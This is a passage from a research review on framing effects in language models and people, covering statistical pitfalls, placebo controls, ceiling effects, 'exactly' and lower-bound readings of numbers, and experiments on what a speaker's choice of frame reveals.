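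Suppose, for example, that a model's true framing gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its answers are close to evenly split. The table gives the standard error of its average gap if we treat the scenarios as a random sample of the ones the researcher cares about.

| Scenarios | Answers per frame for each scenario | Total answers per frame | Standard error of the average gap |
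|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 11.9 points |
| 4 | 300 | 1,200 | 10.2 points |
| 40 | 3 | 120 | 7.2 points |
| 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 3.8 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same four scenarios barely reduces the standard error. Spreading 120 answers over 40 scenarios reduces it much more, although it requires writing 36 more scenarios. An analyst who treated the 1,200 answers to four scenarios as independent observations would report a standard error of about 2 points instead of 10.2. Miller found errors of this kind in real evaluations. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

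*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports 3,280 answers from 82 models, but to only one scenario with one wording per frame. Everyone in the scenario votes for A or B, and those who vote for B die if too few others do the same. Models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the text emphasized individual survival and in 68.8% when it emphasized everyone's survival. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the two texts differ in more than emphasis, since only the individual version states outright that anyone who chooses A will survive. Testing a few more scenarios would do more to show whether the emphasis was responsible than testing another 82 models.

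When the same scenarios appear with and without a manipulation, the analyst should calculate D for each scenario and then average the results. Miller recommends this pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. The subtraction removes the part of a scenario's gap that both conditions share, so the error depends only on how much the change varies across scenarios. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that handles both paired questions and repeated answers.

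### Six models and seven cards

Chandramouli and Gernand used several of these safeguards in a study of whether extra information reduces framing. In each scenario, a sure option kept a third of what was at risk, and a gamble kept everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was 1 in 3 in two scenarios and between 10% and 50% in the other two. Seven cards described features of both options, such as cost, timing and the worst case. A model could read either no cards or a selection of its choice, limited to two, three or four, and it nearly always read as many as the limit allowed.

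Six models made 11,519 choices in all. The table gives their framing gaps in points, using the original and mirrored wordings. Each figure is based on about 120 answers per frame.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
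| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none, but the drop is hard to interpret because the extra step of choosing cards also changed the prompt's format.

The format was the same for two, three and four cards, so the changes between them are easier to interpret. From two cards to four, the gap fell by 7 points for GPT-4.1, 9 for GPT-4o, 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. It rose by 8 points for Qwen3 235B and 30 for GPT-4o-mini. All six 95% intervals exclude zero, but some are wide. For example, the interval for Llama 4 Maverick's fall runs from 2 to 24 points.

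Even these changes may have little to do with framing, because the cards favored the sure option. They described the gamble as slower to take effect, with worse side effects and more people exposed to failure. At the higher limits, at least 90% of each model's runs included the worst-case card. A model that read more cards therefore usually read more reasons to avoid the gamble, which alone could have closed the gap. This doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's results, since under loss wording it chose the sure option 60% of the time with two cards and only 34% with four. Chandramouli and Gernand conclude that separating the possible causes would require cards balanced between the options.

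The small number of topics matters too. Without the outbreak topic, GPT-4.1's gap with cards was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's was at most 3. Chandramouli and Gernand note that their intervals mainly reflect variation across repeated runs on the same prompts, not uncertainty about new scenarios.

They also gave the original scenarios and the cards to 198 students. When students opened no cards or only one, the gap was 19 points (interval 8 to 30). It was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero. This resembles the pattern in several of the models, but the students saw no mirrored scenarios, always answered the gain-worded ones first, and chose how many cards to open. They opened at most one card in 28% of decisions under gain wording and 54% under loss wording. Students who got tired, stopped reading and started gambling would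 produce much the same figures, so the experiment can't show that information reduces framing in people.

### Gains and losses in high-stakes advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang and colleagues used a larger set of 240 scenarios from healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal rights. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt gives either a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a good financial outcome or a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario appeared with four different probabilities, and seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The task is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem, because it describes a single action by its chance of success or of failure.

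The recommendation differed between the two frames in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 42 comparisons (0.6%) were complete reversals between "yes" and "no", so a study that counted only reversals would have missed almost all of the changes. The most common change, with 1,301 cases, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 went from "yes" under gain wording to "uncertain" under loss wording. Together these account for 92% of the changes, so loss wording mostly moved the advice one step toward "no".

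Random variation raises a framing gap as often as it lowers it, but it can only add to a count of changed answers, so the count needs a baseline. To get one, Zhang and colleagues repeated their prompts in a follow-up with three models and 32 scenarios in more conversational language. Two answers to the same frame differed 7.1% of the time, even at a temperature of zero, while answers to different frames differed 34.3% of the time. The frame accounted for about 27 percentage points of disagreement beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency.

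Stating both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, reduced the share of changed recommendations to 6.7%. This is useful for anyone building a tool that gives advice, but the result was almost guaranteed because Zhang and colleagues put both probabilities into one standard sentence, which made the gain and loss prompts identical. The remaining changes can only come from a model answering the same prompt differently, which all three explanations predict. When the prompts kept their frames but included an instruction to base the advice on the probabilities and not on their wording, 22.8% of recommendations still changed.

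The pragmatic account fits these results at least as well as the others. Users who write that their investment has a 40% chance of not paying off may have doubts about it, and a good adviser might respond to those doubts. Zhang and colleagues did not vary users' reasons for choosing their words, so their experiment can't show whether the models were responding to such doubts.

### Placebo sentences

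A placebo sentence measures the effect of merely adding text, which can be large. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as one to argue that remote work helps productivity and another to argue that it harms productivity. The models usually tried to follow both. When a few words of meaningless filler came before the second instruction, the Qwen models followed only the second instruction 42% of the time. Meaningful phrases, such as a claim to be the system administrator, made all five models favor the second instruction more than the filler did. Comparing these phrases with no added text would have exaggerated the effect of their meaning on the Qwen models.

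The most important comparison in a framing experiment is therefore between the manipulation and a placebo sentence. D should be the gap with the placebo minus the gap with the manipulation. The plain prompt is still worth running to check whether the placebo changes the gap by itself.

A good placebo shares as many words as possible with the manipulation. If the manipulation is "A coin toss decided how we worded the outcomes", the placebo could be "A coin toss decided how we numbered the pages". Both sentences mention chance and suggest an experiment, but only the first concerns the frame. Without such a placebo, an experimenter might attribute a change in the model's answers to the meaning of the added sentence when any extra text would have caused it.

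A placebo doesn't control for every side effect of a manipulation, because the manipulation could change what a model infers about a scenario in ways that the placebo does not. Lin describes a similar effect in an experiment by Gui and Toubia, where a higher price for a product apparently led a model to infer that competitors' prices and other market conditions had changed too.

### Ceiling effects

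Because a share cannot exceed 100%, a gap can shrink even when the frame matters as much as before. Suppose a model takes the sure option 75% of the time under gain wording and 25% under loss wording. The odds of a sure choice are then 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, so loss wording divides the odds by nine. If a strong argument for the sure option multiplies the odds by 27 under both wordings, the shares become 99% and 90%. The gap falls from 50 points to 9, although loss wording still divides the odds by nine.

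Something like this probably happened with the information cards. Once models could read the cards, all six took the sure option at least 96% of the time under gain wording, so almost anything that made them choose it more often had to narrow the gap. Across all the wordings that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap fell from 30 points without cards to 8 with four. Yet loss wording cut the model's odds of choosing the sure option by a factor of about eight in both conditions, although the factor with four cards could be anywhere from 2 to 30.

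An experimenter who sees only the smaller gap may wrongly conclude that the model has become less sensitive to wording. Reporting all four shares and comparing the odds as well as the percentages helps prevent this mistake. A better solution is to avoid the ceiling by adjusting the number of certain survivors until the model chooses each option reasonably often under both frames. If the gap starts near zero, as it does in many reasoning models, a manipulation can't shrink it noticeably.

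### Equivalence thresholds

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be large. After students opened four cards, their gap was 6 points, with an interval from −6 to 17. This interval is compatible with no framing effect or with one nearly as large as the 19-point gap they showed after reading little or nothing.

To claim that a gap has gone, a researcher needs to define how small it must be. Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold of 10 points in a written plan, after a first batch of 360 runs and before the other 11,159. A gap passed only if its whole 95% interval lay between −10 and 10 points. Of the 18 gaps with cards, two passed, ten were clearly large enough to matter, and six were inconclusive. GPT-4.1 passed at four cards with an interval from 0.3 to 9.4 points, so its gap was probably real but small. The threshold affects the result. Of all 24 gaps, including those without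 cards, none would have passed at 5 points and six would have passed at 15.

Passing such a test takes a lot of data. With 200 answers per frame near 50%, the interval extends 9.8 points on either side of the estimate, so even a model with no framing gap would pass only if its estimate fell within 0.2 points of zero. With 800 answers per frame, it would pass about 96% of the time. The same rule applies to the claim that a manipulation made no difference. With four cells of 200 answers, the margin on D is 14 points, so the interval can never fit inside a 10-point threshold.

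Researchers should choose the main comparison in advance too, because language models make it easy to try many. If none of 20 independent comparisons reflects a real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends naming one or a few comparisons beforehand and reporting every prompt variant tried, including abandoned ones.

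### Comprehension checks

A comprehension check tests whether the model registered the manipulation. The experimenter might ask how many people die under the sure program, or who decided on the wording. If the model has read that a coin flip decided the wording but answers that the speaker chose it deliberately, it did not register the manipulation, and its framing gap is not evidence that it follows frames regardless of their source.

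Another useful check is whether the model identifies "200 saved" and "400 die" as the same outcome for 600 people. The bias account assumes that it does. If it doesn't, its changing choices may come from misunderstanding the facts.

The timing of these questions matters because, as Armstrong found, a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. If a question about deaths came before the choice, it would also introduce loss wording into the gain condition. Experimenters can ask the questions after the choice or in a separate conversation. A separate conversation keeps the questions from affecting the choice, but the answers show only that the model can understand the sentence. Lin warns that models may have an ability without using it in a particular test. Asking after the choice tests understanding in the same conversation as the decision, but the model may still repeat the sentence about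 the coin correctly without having used it to decide.

Discarding every failed run is risky. If a model fails more often under loss wording, the remaining runs may differ between the frames in ways that random assignment had ruled out. Reporting the gap with and without the failed runs shows how much the conclusion depends on excluding them.

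## Stating the quantities exactly

In the disease problem, the two sure options have the same outcome only if their numbers are exact. If "200 people will be saved" means "at least 200", more than 200 might be saved, and if "400 people will die" means "at least 400", more than 400 might die. According to the *lower-bound hypothesis*, the framing effect occurs because many people read the numbers this way. If the hypothesis also holds for a language model, adding "exactly" to the numbers should eliminate the model's framing effect.

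### Why a minimum changes the better choice

Suppose a reader takes "200 saved" to mean any number from 200 to 600, each equally likely. The sure option then saves 400 people on average. If the same reader takes "400 die" to mean anything from 400 to 600 deaths, the average is 500 deaths, which leaves 100 survivors. The gamble saves 200 on average under either wording, because each of its outcomes covers all 600 people and its probabilities add up to one.

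| Sure option | Possible survivors | Average survivors | Gamble's average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "200 people will be saved" | 200 to 600 | 400 | 200 | Sure option |
| "400 people will die" | 0 to 200 | 100 | 200 | Gamble |

Anyone who wants to save as many people as possible should therefore take the sure option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording. Most students in each of Tversky and Kahneman's two groups chose this way. This explanation doesn't need a reference point or any special attitude to losses.

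The argument doesn't depend on the equal chances, which only simplify the arithmetic. Any chance of more than 200 survivors raises the average number of survivors under "saved" above 200, and any chance of more than 400 deaths lowers the average under "die" below 200. A reader who gives the minimum reading a probability of q, and otherwise takes the numbers as exact, expects 200 + 200q survivors under "saved" and 200 − 100q under "die". If q is 0.1, the averages are 220 and 190, which is enough to make a reader who cares only about the average switch choices between the two wordings.

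The gain wording moves the average twice as far as the loss wording because it leaves twice as many people unaccounted for. The imbalance reverses when 400 people are certain to survive and the gamble has a two-thirds chance of saving everyone. The average is then 500 survivors for "400 saved", which is 100 more than under the exact reading, and 200 survivors for "200 die", which is 200 fewer. An experimenter can use both versions to check whether a frame's influence grows with the number of people it leaves unaccounted for.

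### What a number can mean

Numbers in ordinary sentences can be read in at least four ways. "A jury has 12 members" means exactly 12. "You need 200 points to qualify" means at least 200, "the elevator holds eight people" means at most eight, and "200 people came to the march" usually means roughly 200. The context normally makes clear which one the speaker intends. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, cites evidence that even five-year-olds take a number as a minimum in some contexts.

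Linguists disagree about where these readings come from, and *Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) describes the main positions. Horn and Levinson think "200" literally means at least 200. A listener infers "exactly 200" by implicature, reasoning that a speaker who knew of more survivors would have given the larger number. Geurts thinks number words are ambiguous between an exact sense, which is usually preferred, and a minimum sense. Carston, Kempson and Cormack think the literal meaning doesn't specify either sense, so the listener has to infer it from context.

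The dispute affects what we can infer about a model from a lower-bound reading. If Horn and Levinson are right, a model that takes "200" as a minimum has understood the literal meaning but missed an implicature. Weak pragmatic skills would then produce a larger framing gap, whereas inferring the speaker's attitude from the frame takes some pragmatic skill. If Geurts or Carston is right, the same reading is a judgment about context, which could be good or bad.

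It also affects whether switching is rational. Choosing the sure option makes sense for someone who believes that at least 200 people will live, but Fisher points out that this belief also needs justification. In the disease problem, people are told to treat the consequences as exact scientific estimates, which favors the exact reading. But an estimate may still not specify how many people beyond the first 200 will live. The sure option also leaves out some of the 600, while the gamble accounts for all of them, and a careful reader might infer from this that the sure outcome is less settled.

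### Adding "exactly"

The psychologist David Mandel ran the best-known tests of the hypothesis in 2014. In one of them, as Fisher describes it, participants chose between two plans for 600 people stranded in a war-torn region. Each participant saw one frame, in which the number in the sure option either stood alone or followed "exactly" or "at least". The framing effect was large with "at least", medium-sized with bare numbers, and not statistically significant with "exactly".

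The percentages are less decisive than that summary. *Exactly*, a 2013 blog post by the psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, reports that with bare numbers, 58% chose the sure option under gain wording and 26% under loss wording. With "exactly", the shares were 59% and 43%, so the framing gap fell from 32 points to 16. But each condition had only about 38 people, and the margin of error on that 16-point drop is about 31 points. The data are compatible with "exactly" removing the whole framing effect or making no difference to it. Mandel put more weight on another measure, the strength of people's preferences.

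Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect on both measures, even with the word "exactly" in the problem. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

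Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) used Mandel's "exactly" wording too. They added instructions and questionnaires to make sure participants took the numbers as exact, and still found a framing effect.

Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, tested 52 students in German. Each student answered under both frames, with word puzzles and sentence ratings in between, and "exactly" came before both the sure numbers and the gamble's probabilities. The framing gap was a statistically significant 17 points. Precise numbers don't prevent attribute framing either. The students also decided whether to give more money to a research team, and 92% approved the request when told that exactly 30 of the team's last 50 projects had been successful, compared with 65% when told that exactly 20 had been unsuccessful.

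| Experiment | Wording | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel's 2014 experiment | Bare number | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel's 2014 experiment | "Exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes | "Exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| Claus and Walch | "Exactly" | 52% | 35% | 17 points |

These results conflict less than the debate about them suggests. Mandel's gap with "exactly" is almost the same size as Claus and Walch's, but only Claus and Walch's was statistically significant, partly because they compared each person's own two answers, which is more precise. Fisher reports Mandel's reply that the replication's results do not differ significantly from the original ones. Mandel also noticed that participants in the replication hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least", although those words describe very different prospects.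 If people overlook "at least", their indifference to "exactly" is weak evidence of how they read a bare number.

A framing effect fairly clearly remains with exact numbers, but it is unclear how much "exactly" reduces it. With 98 people per condition, the difference between the gaps has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the replication could easily have missed a 16-point reduction. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 384 people in each of the four conditions. Lower-bound readings may still account for part of the usual effect, as Fisher also concludes, but they can't account for all of it.

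### Asking people how they read the number

In another 2014 experiment, Mandel asked participants after their choice whether they had taken the number to mean at least, exactly or at most that many. Of the participants, 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Those who answered "at least" showed the usual framing effect, and those who answered "exactly" showed none. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) reports that the few who answered "at most" showed a reversed effect. Overall, 76% of participants had picked the option that was better under their own readings of both.

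This looks like strong support, but the question came immediately after the choice. Someone who has just picked the sure 200 survivors can justify that choice by saying that they expected more than 200. Claus and Walch describe an earlier experiment by Claus that put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question. There, 79% of people reported a precise reading, and the framing effect appeared among them as well as among the others. (After a delay, people may be reporting how they would read the sentence now, so this method has a weakness too.)

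Mandel also changed people's readings by giving a reason for the numbers. When the story included the detail that only 200 vaccines were available, 71% took "200 saved" as a maximum and 64% took "400 die" as a minimum. Both readings allow between 0 and 200 survivors, so the framing effect should disappear, as Jou, Shanteau and Harris found in 1996 with stories that included this kind of reason. The hypothesis also predicts that most people will prefer the gamble under both frames, because if every number in that range is equally likely, the sure option saves only 100 people on average.

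A second experiment by Claus and Walch, with 101 students, is harder to explain with the hypothesis. They compared the German equivalents of "at most" and "up to". Both phrases set a maximum, so a reader who cares only about the range of possible outcomes should treat them alike. Students showed the usual framing effect with "up to", but the effect reversed with "at most". Claus and Walch think "at most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be. Calling that good news would sound odd, but "up to 200 people will be saved" can be good news. The tone of a description seems to influence choices even when the possible outcomes are the same.

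### Stating both the saved and the dead

Experimenters can also make the outcome clear by completing the sure option, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) recounts Kühberger's 1995 argument that the sure option in the classic problem leaves out what happens to some of the people, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. Completing the sure option made the framing effect disappear. Mandel also found no effect when both options were complete, and the share of people who read the number as a minimum fell from 64% to 24%.

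However, completing an option does more than adding "exactly" does. "Exactly 200 people will be saved" fixes the number but mentions only the good side, while the completed version also mentions the bad side. Kühberger's explanation of the 1995 result is that people attend to what the text mentions, so a sure gain looks purely good and a sure loss purely bad, but a completed option looks mixed. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be unsure about the number.

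*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) shows that the two explanations are hard to tell apart in experiments of this kind. An option scores +1 if its description mentions only its good side, −1 if it mentions only its bad side, and 0 if it mentions both. The score reflects the description's tone, but a lower-bound reading also shifts the option's average in the same direction. "At least 200 saved" raises the average, and "at least 400 not saved" lowers it. In their simplest forms, both explanations therefore predict that people prefer the option with the higher score. Adding "exactly" can separate them because it removes the lower-bound reading but keeps the description one-sided.

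DeKay tested all nine combinations of complete and incomplete options in each frame, with 1,697 American adults. Each person made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table gives the wording for a version with 600 people at risk.

| Sure option, gain / loss | Gamble, gain / loss | Sure option, gain | Sure option, loss | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 saved / 400 die | Complete / complete | 76% | 53% | 24 points |
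| Complete / complete | Complete / complete | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | Complete / complete | 65% | 75% | −10 points |
| 200 saved / 400 die | 2/3 chance none saved / 1/3 chance none die | 89% | 18% | 71 points |
| 400 not saved / 200 do not die | 1/3 chance all saved / 2/3 chance all die | 38% | 79% | −41 points |

The third row repeats Kühberger's earlier finding that the effect reverses when the sure option mentions only what won't happen. Its gain version still contains the word "saved" and its loss version the word "die", so those two words can't explain the choice there. The last two rows show how much incomplete descriptions can change people's choices when both options are one-sided.

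The 10-point gap between complete options contradicts most earlier research, including Mandel's. It is statistically significant in a sample of 477 people, whereas the earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 and may have been too small to detect it. Completing both options therefore removed more than half of the usual gap but not all of it. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". A model accounted for the remaining gap by giving the milder phrases about 23% of the force of the stronger ones. DeKay estimated that figure from the new data, but it also fit the results of an earlier experiment.

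DeKay's data also pose a difficulty for the lower-bound hypothesis. The description of the gamble affected choices nearly twice as much as the description of the sure option. Mandel had found that people were less likely to read the number in an incompletely described gamble as a minimum, so under the hypothesis the gamble's description should have had the smaller effect.

An experimenter can go further and use the wording "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die" for everyone, as Druckman did in 2001. A single version can't show a framing gap, but it provides a baseline for the gain and loss versions. If a model chooses the sure option 60% of the time with this neutral wording, 80% with gain wording and 55% with loss wording, most of the framing effect comes from the gain wording.

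### Stated payments

Gambles for money raise a different objection, because it would be strange to read "$2" as "at least $2" when the experimenter is stating what they will pay. Kühberger describes an experiment in which people choose between winning $2 for sure and a one-third chance of winning $6. In the loss version, they first receive $6 and then choose between losing $4 for sure and a two-thirds chance of losing all $6, so the final amounts are the same. Yet Kühberger and colleagues found in 2002 that people were more cautious with gains and took more risks with losses, with both real and hypothetical payments, when the amounts were large enough.

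Something other than a lower-bound reading must cause that difference, and it could also affect choices in the disease problem. The objection is weaker when people really receive $6 and then lose some, because they experience an actual loss, and Kühberger notes that researchers call this a reflection effect, not a framing effect. Other sums of money are forecasts, not stated payments. A forecast that an investment will keep $5,000 is closer to the forecast of 200 survivors, and Mandel cites work by Teigen and Nikolaisen as evidence that people often read such forecasts as minimums.

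A bet with stated payments is a useful comparison for a language model. If the model's framing gap is as large on the bet as on the disease problem, lower-bound readings are probably not the cause. A smaller gap would be ambiguous, because a bet stated only in numbers also lacks the disease problem's familiar story.

### How language models read "some" and "good"

The sentence "Some cookies were eaten" is literally true even if all of them were eaten. Listeners usually infer that some are left, because a speaker who knew they were all gone would have said "all". This inference is a *scalar implicature*. On Horn and Levinson's view, "200" literally means "at least 200", and listeners take it to mean "exactly 200" by the same reasoning. If they are right, a model that draws scalar implicatures reliably should be less likely to read the number in the sure option as a minimum.

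Early models seemed to connect "some" with "not all". In *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, Cho and Kim (2024) compared the models' internal representations of 198 sentences, such as "Some information should be secret", with those of a "not all" version and a "possibly all" version of each. The "not all" version was closer in 170 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2. This is weak evidence of inference, since similar representations may only mean that the phrases appear in similar texts. In people, the inference also depends on the question the speaker is answering. For example, "some" suggests "not all" more strongly after a question about all students than after one about any students. GPT-2's predictions differed slightly between such questions, but BERT's did not.

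A broader test gave less consistent results. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "good" and "excellent", with 100 sentences for each pair. One method compared the probabilities a model gave to "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". In the others, the model was asked directly which conclusion followed. Qwen2 models rarely favored "not excellent" by the first method, but in some cases chose it almost every time when asked to pick between the two. Across models, results from the two kinds of method were weakly correlated, typically at 0.10 to 0.25.

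The models were small by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters in the Qwen2 family, so their scores are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The disagreement between methods still matters for framing experiments, because a model that answers "exactly 200" when asked what a number means may not use that reading when it chooses. Near-perfect scores would not show humanlike understanding, because people readily infer "not all" from "some" but are much less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". Only some of the models showed a gradual pattern of this kind.

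Two of the framing studies described earlier used prompts similar to those in this section, but neither shows whether precision or balance matters. Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrase included "exactly" but also changed other wording, so the effect of that word can't be isolated. Zhang and colleagues' prompts with both probabilities were identical for the two frames, so they can't show whether balance reduces the difference between frames.

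### Prompts that separate precision from balance

To separate the effects of adding "exactly" and completing the sure option, an experimenter can test each change alone, both together and neither, under both gain and loss wording. This requires eight prompts per scenario.

| Version | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 200 people will be saved. | 400 people will die. |
| Exact | Exactly 200 people will be saved. | Exactly 400 people will die. |
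| Complete | 200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved. | 400 people will die and 200 people will not die. |
| Exact and complete | Exactly 200 people will be saved and exactly 400 people will not be saved. | Exactly 400 people will die and exactly 200 people will not die. |

The wording of the gamble stays the same within each frame and always includes both outcomes. Two more prompts, with "at least 200 people will be saved" and "at least 400 people will die", show whether the model's choices respond to this kind of information at all. The placebo can be a clause about when the program starts.

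Before collecting any choices, the experimenter should find out how the model interprets each sure option. In separate conversations, the prompt describes one option alone and asks for the smallest and largest number of the 600 people who could survive, and the expected average. "Survive" suits both frames, so the wording of the question can stay the same. The form of a question can change the answer, so a more concrete one is also worth asking, such as whether 250 people could survive under this program. A model that interprets the numbers as lower bounds should answer yes after "200 people will be saved" and no after "400 people will die".

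Suppose the framing gap is 40 points with the bare wording, 25 with the exact wording and 10 with each of the complete wordings. Fixing the number removed 15 points, and then mentioning the other side removed another 15. Adding "exactly" to a complete option changed nothing, presumably because the option was already clear. The remaining 10 points must come from something all four versions share, such as the contrast between "saved" and "die". Without the exact wording, the experimenter would see only a fall from 40 to 10 and might attribute all of it to clearer numbers.

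| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The model gives a range such as 200 to 600, and "exactly" closes the gap | A lower-bound reading caused the gap. |
| The model already takes the bare numbers as exact, but "exactly" closes the gap | The word has some other effect, such as prompting the model to calculate or to recognize a framing experiment. |
| The gap survives "exactly" but closes when the option is complete | The one-sided description matters. This fits the bias account, but the model may also be inferring the speaker's attitude from what the speaker mentions. |
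| The gap survives in all four versions | Uncertainty about the number is not the main cause. Bias, imitation and an inference about the speaker's attitude all remain possible. |
| The gap is the same with "at least" as with "exactly" | The model's choices ignore this information, so the test can't show how it reads a bare number. |

A further test measures the size of the effect by varying the gamble's chance of saving everyone and finding the chance at which the model switches from the sure option to the gamble. A model that reads the numbers as exact and maximizes the average number of survivors should switch at 1/3 under both frames. Under the lower-bound reading from the start of this section, "200 saved" means an average of 400 survivors, so the model should switch at 2/3. "400 die" means an average of 100 survivors, so it should switch at 1/6.

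Prospect theory predicts a much smaller difference. In a standard version given by Kühberger, the value of an outcome grows with its size raised to the power 0.88. If we ignore the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the switching point under gain wording is (200/600)^0.88, or 0.38. Under loss wording, the sure option is as bad as a chance of (400/600)^0.88, or 0.70, that everyone dies, so the switching point is a 0.30 chance of saving everyone. The two points are 0.08 apart, compared with 0.50 for the lower-bound reading.

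The model's own estimates allow a sharper prediction. If its estimates are 300 survivors after "200 people will be saved" and 150 after "400 people will die", its switching points should be near 0.50 and 0.25, respectively. General risk aversion would raise both points, so the gap between them is more informative than either point alone. If adding "exactly" brings the two estimates together but does not shrink that gap, the model's interpretation of the numbers does not drive its choice.

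## Testing whether the wording carries information

Even when a problem states exactly how many people will live, the choice of "survive" over "die" can carry additional information, but only if speakers choose frames according to the circumstances. That information can affect a listener's decision only if the listener infers those circumstances from the frame. Psychologists have tested both conditions in people, mostly with attribute frames, and the tests can be adapted for language models.

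### How people choose a frame

McKenzie and Nelson's *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003) reports pencil-and-paper experiments about cups of water and medical treatments. Sher and McKenzie summarize the results in terms of a *reference point*, the level that a speaker starts from, expects or considers normal. The half-empty cup described earlier is one example. In another, people describing a treatment were more likely to give its death rate if that rate was higher than usual. Other participants, who saw only the description, accurately inferred the reference point.

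Emptiness and death both sound bad, so tone could have influenced these choices. Sher and McKenzie's 2006 dice experiment avoids this problem because neither outcome it asks about is good or bad. People rolled a six-sided die six times and described the outcome. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, so about five black rolls would be normal. Others had the colors reversed. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted the dice so that people with different expectations could get the same result. Among those who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% reported the number of black rolls if black was the rare color on their die, compared with 36% if it was the common color. This difference must come from what people expected.

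Speakers' opinions, as well as their expectations, affect which wording they choose. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to describe a company's research team to a supervisor. Half read about a brilliant team with revolutionary successes and valiant failures, and half about an utterly incompetent one. Both teams had the same success rate, but the brilliant team took on harder projects, so it wasn't obvious whether the success rate or the failure rate was high for each team. Participants completed a sentence by giving either the successes or the failures, and they mentioned successes much more often for the brilliant team.

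McKenzie and colleagues describe a matching result from a 1989 study by Duchon and others. Like Claus and Walch's students, people playing supervisors gave a team more money when they read about its successes than when they read about its failures. If people tend to describe good teams by their successes, the supervisors who read about successes had some reason to be more generous.

### What listeners infer

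Asking people what they infer from a frame may prompt them to think about it for the first time. Sher and McKenzie avoided this by using two glasses, one full of water and one empty. "Just to get things started," they asked participants to pour water from one into the other and place "a half-full cup" in a marked square. They asked other participants to place "a half-empty cup" there instead. After pouring, both glasses were half full, so either fit the request. When the request was for a half-empty cup, participants more often supplied the glass that had started full. The same happened with cups a quarter or three quarters full, and follow-up questionnaires showed that participants hadn't guessed the purpose of the task.

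These experiments don't show whether the inference changes anyone's judgment. People who read "15% die" might infer that the treatment is worse than usual but dislike it only because the word "die" is unpleasant. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) separated the two possibilities by splitting the usual experiment between two groups. Each person in the first group saw one of the two frames and estimated the typical value, such as the usual rate for treatments of that kind. Each person in the second group received one of these estimates, along with a full description that favored neither frame. The second group's evaluations still differed according to which frame the person who made the estimate had seen.

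Inference alone can therefore produce an attribute framing effect. It may not explain all of the usual effect, because people who read "15% die" could respond to both the implied comparison and the unpleasant word. The design may also exaggerate the role of inference, since a written estimate is harder to ignore than a passing impression. In the paper's other experiment, the basketball experts described earlier already knew the typical value and showed a smaller effect, which supports the same conclusion.

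### A model as speaker

A language model can take both roles in the treatment scenario from Leong and colleagues, where patients with a rare disease have had the same treatment for 20 years and a new one has just finished testing.

| Task | What the prompt contains | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Full results for the new and the standard treatment | Completes a sentence about the new treatment with its survival rate or its death rate |
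| Listener, usual rate | The new treatment's result in one frame | Estimates the standard treatment's result |
| Listener, opinion | The same | Rates how highly the writer thinks of the new treatment |
| Choice | The same | Chooses the new or the standard treatment |
| Choice with the fact supplied | The same, plus the standard treatment's result | Chooses the new or the standard treatment |

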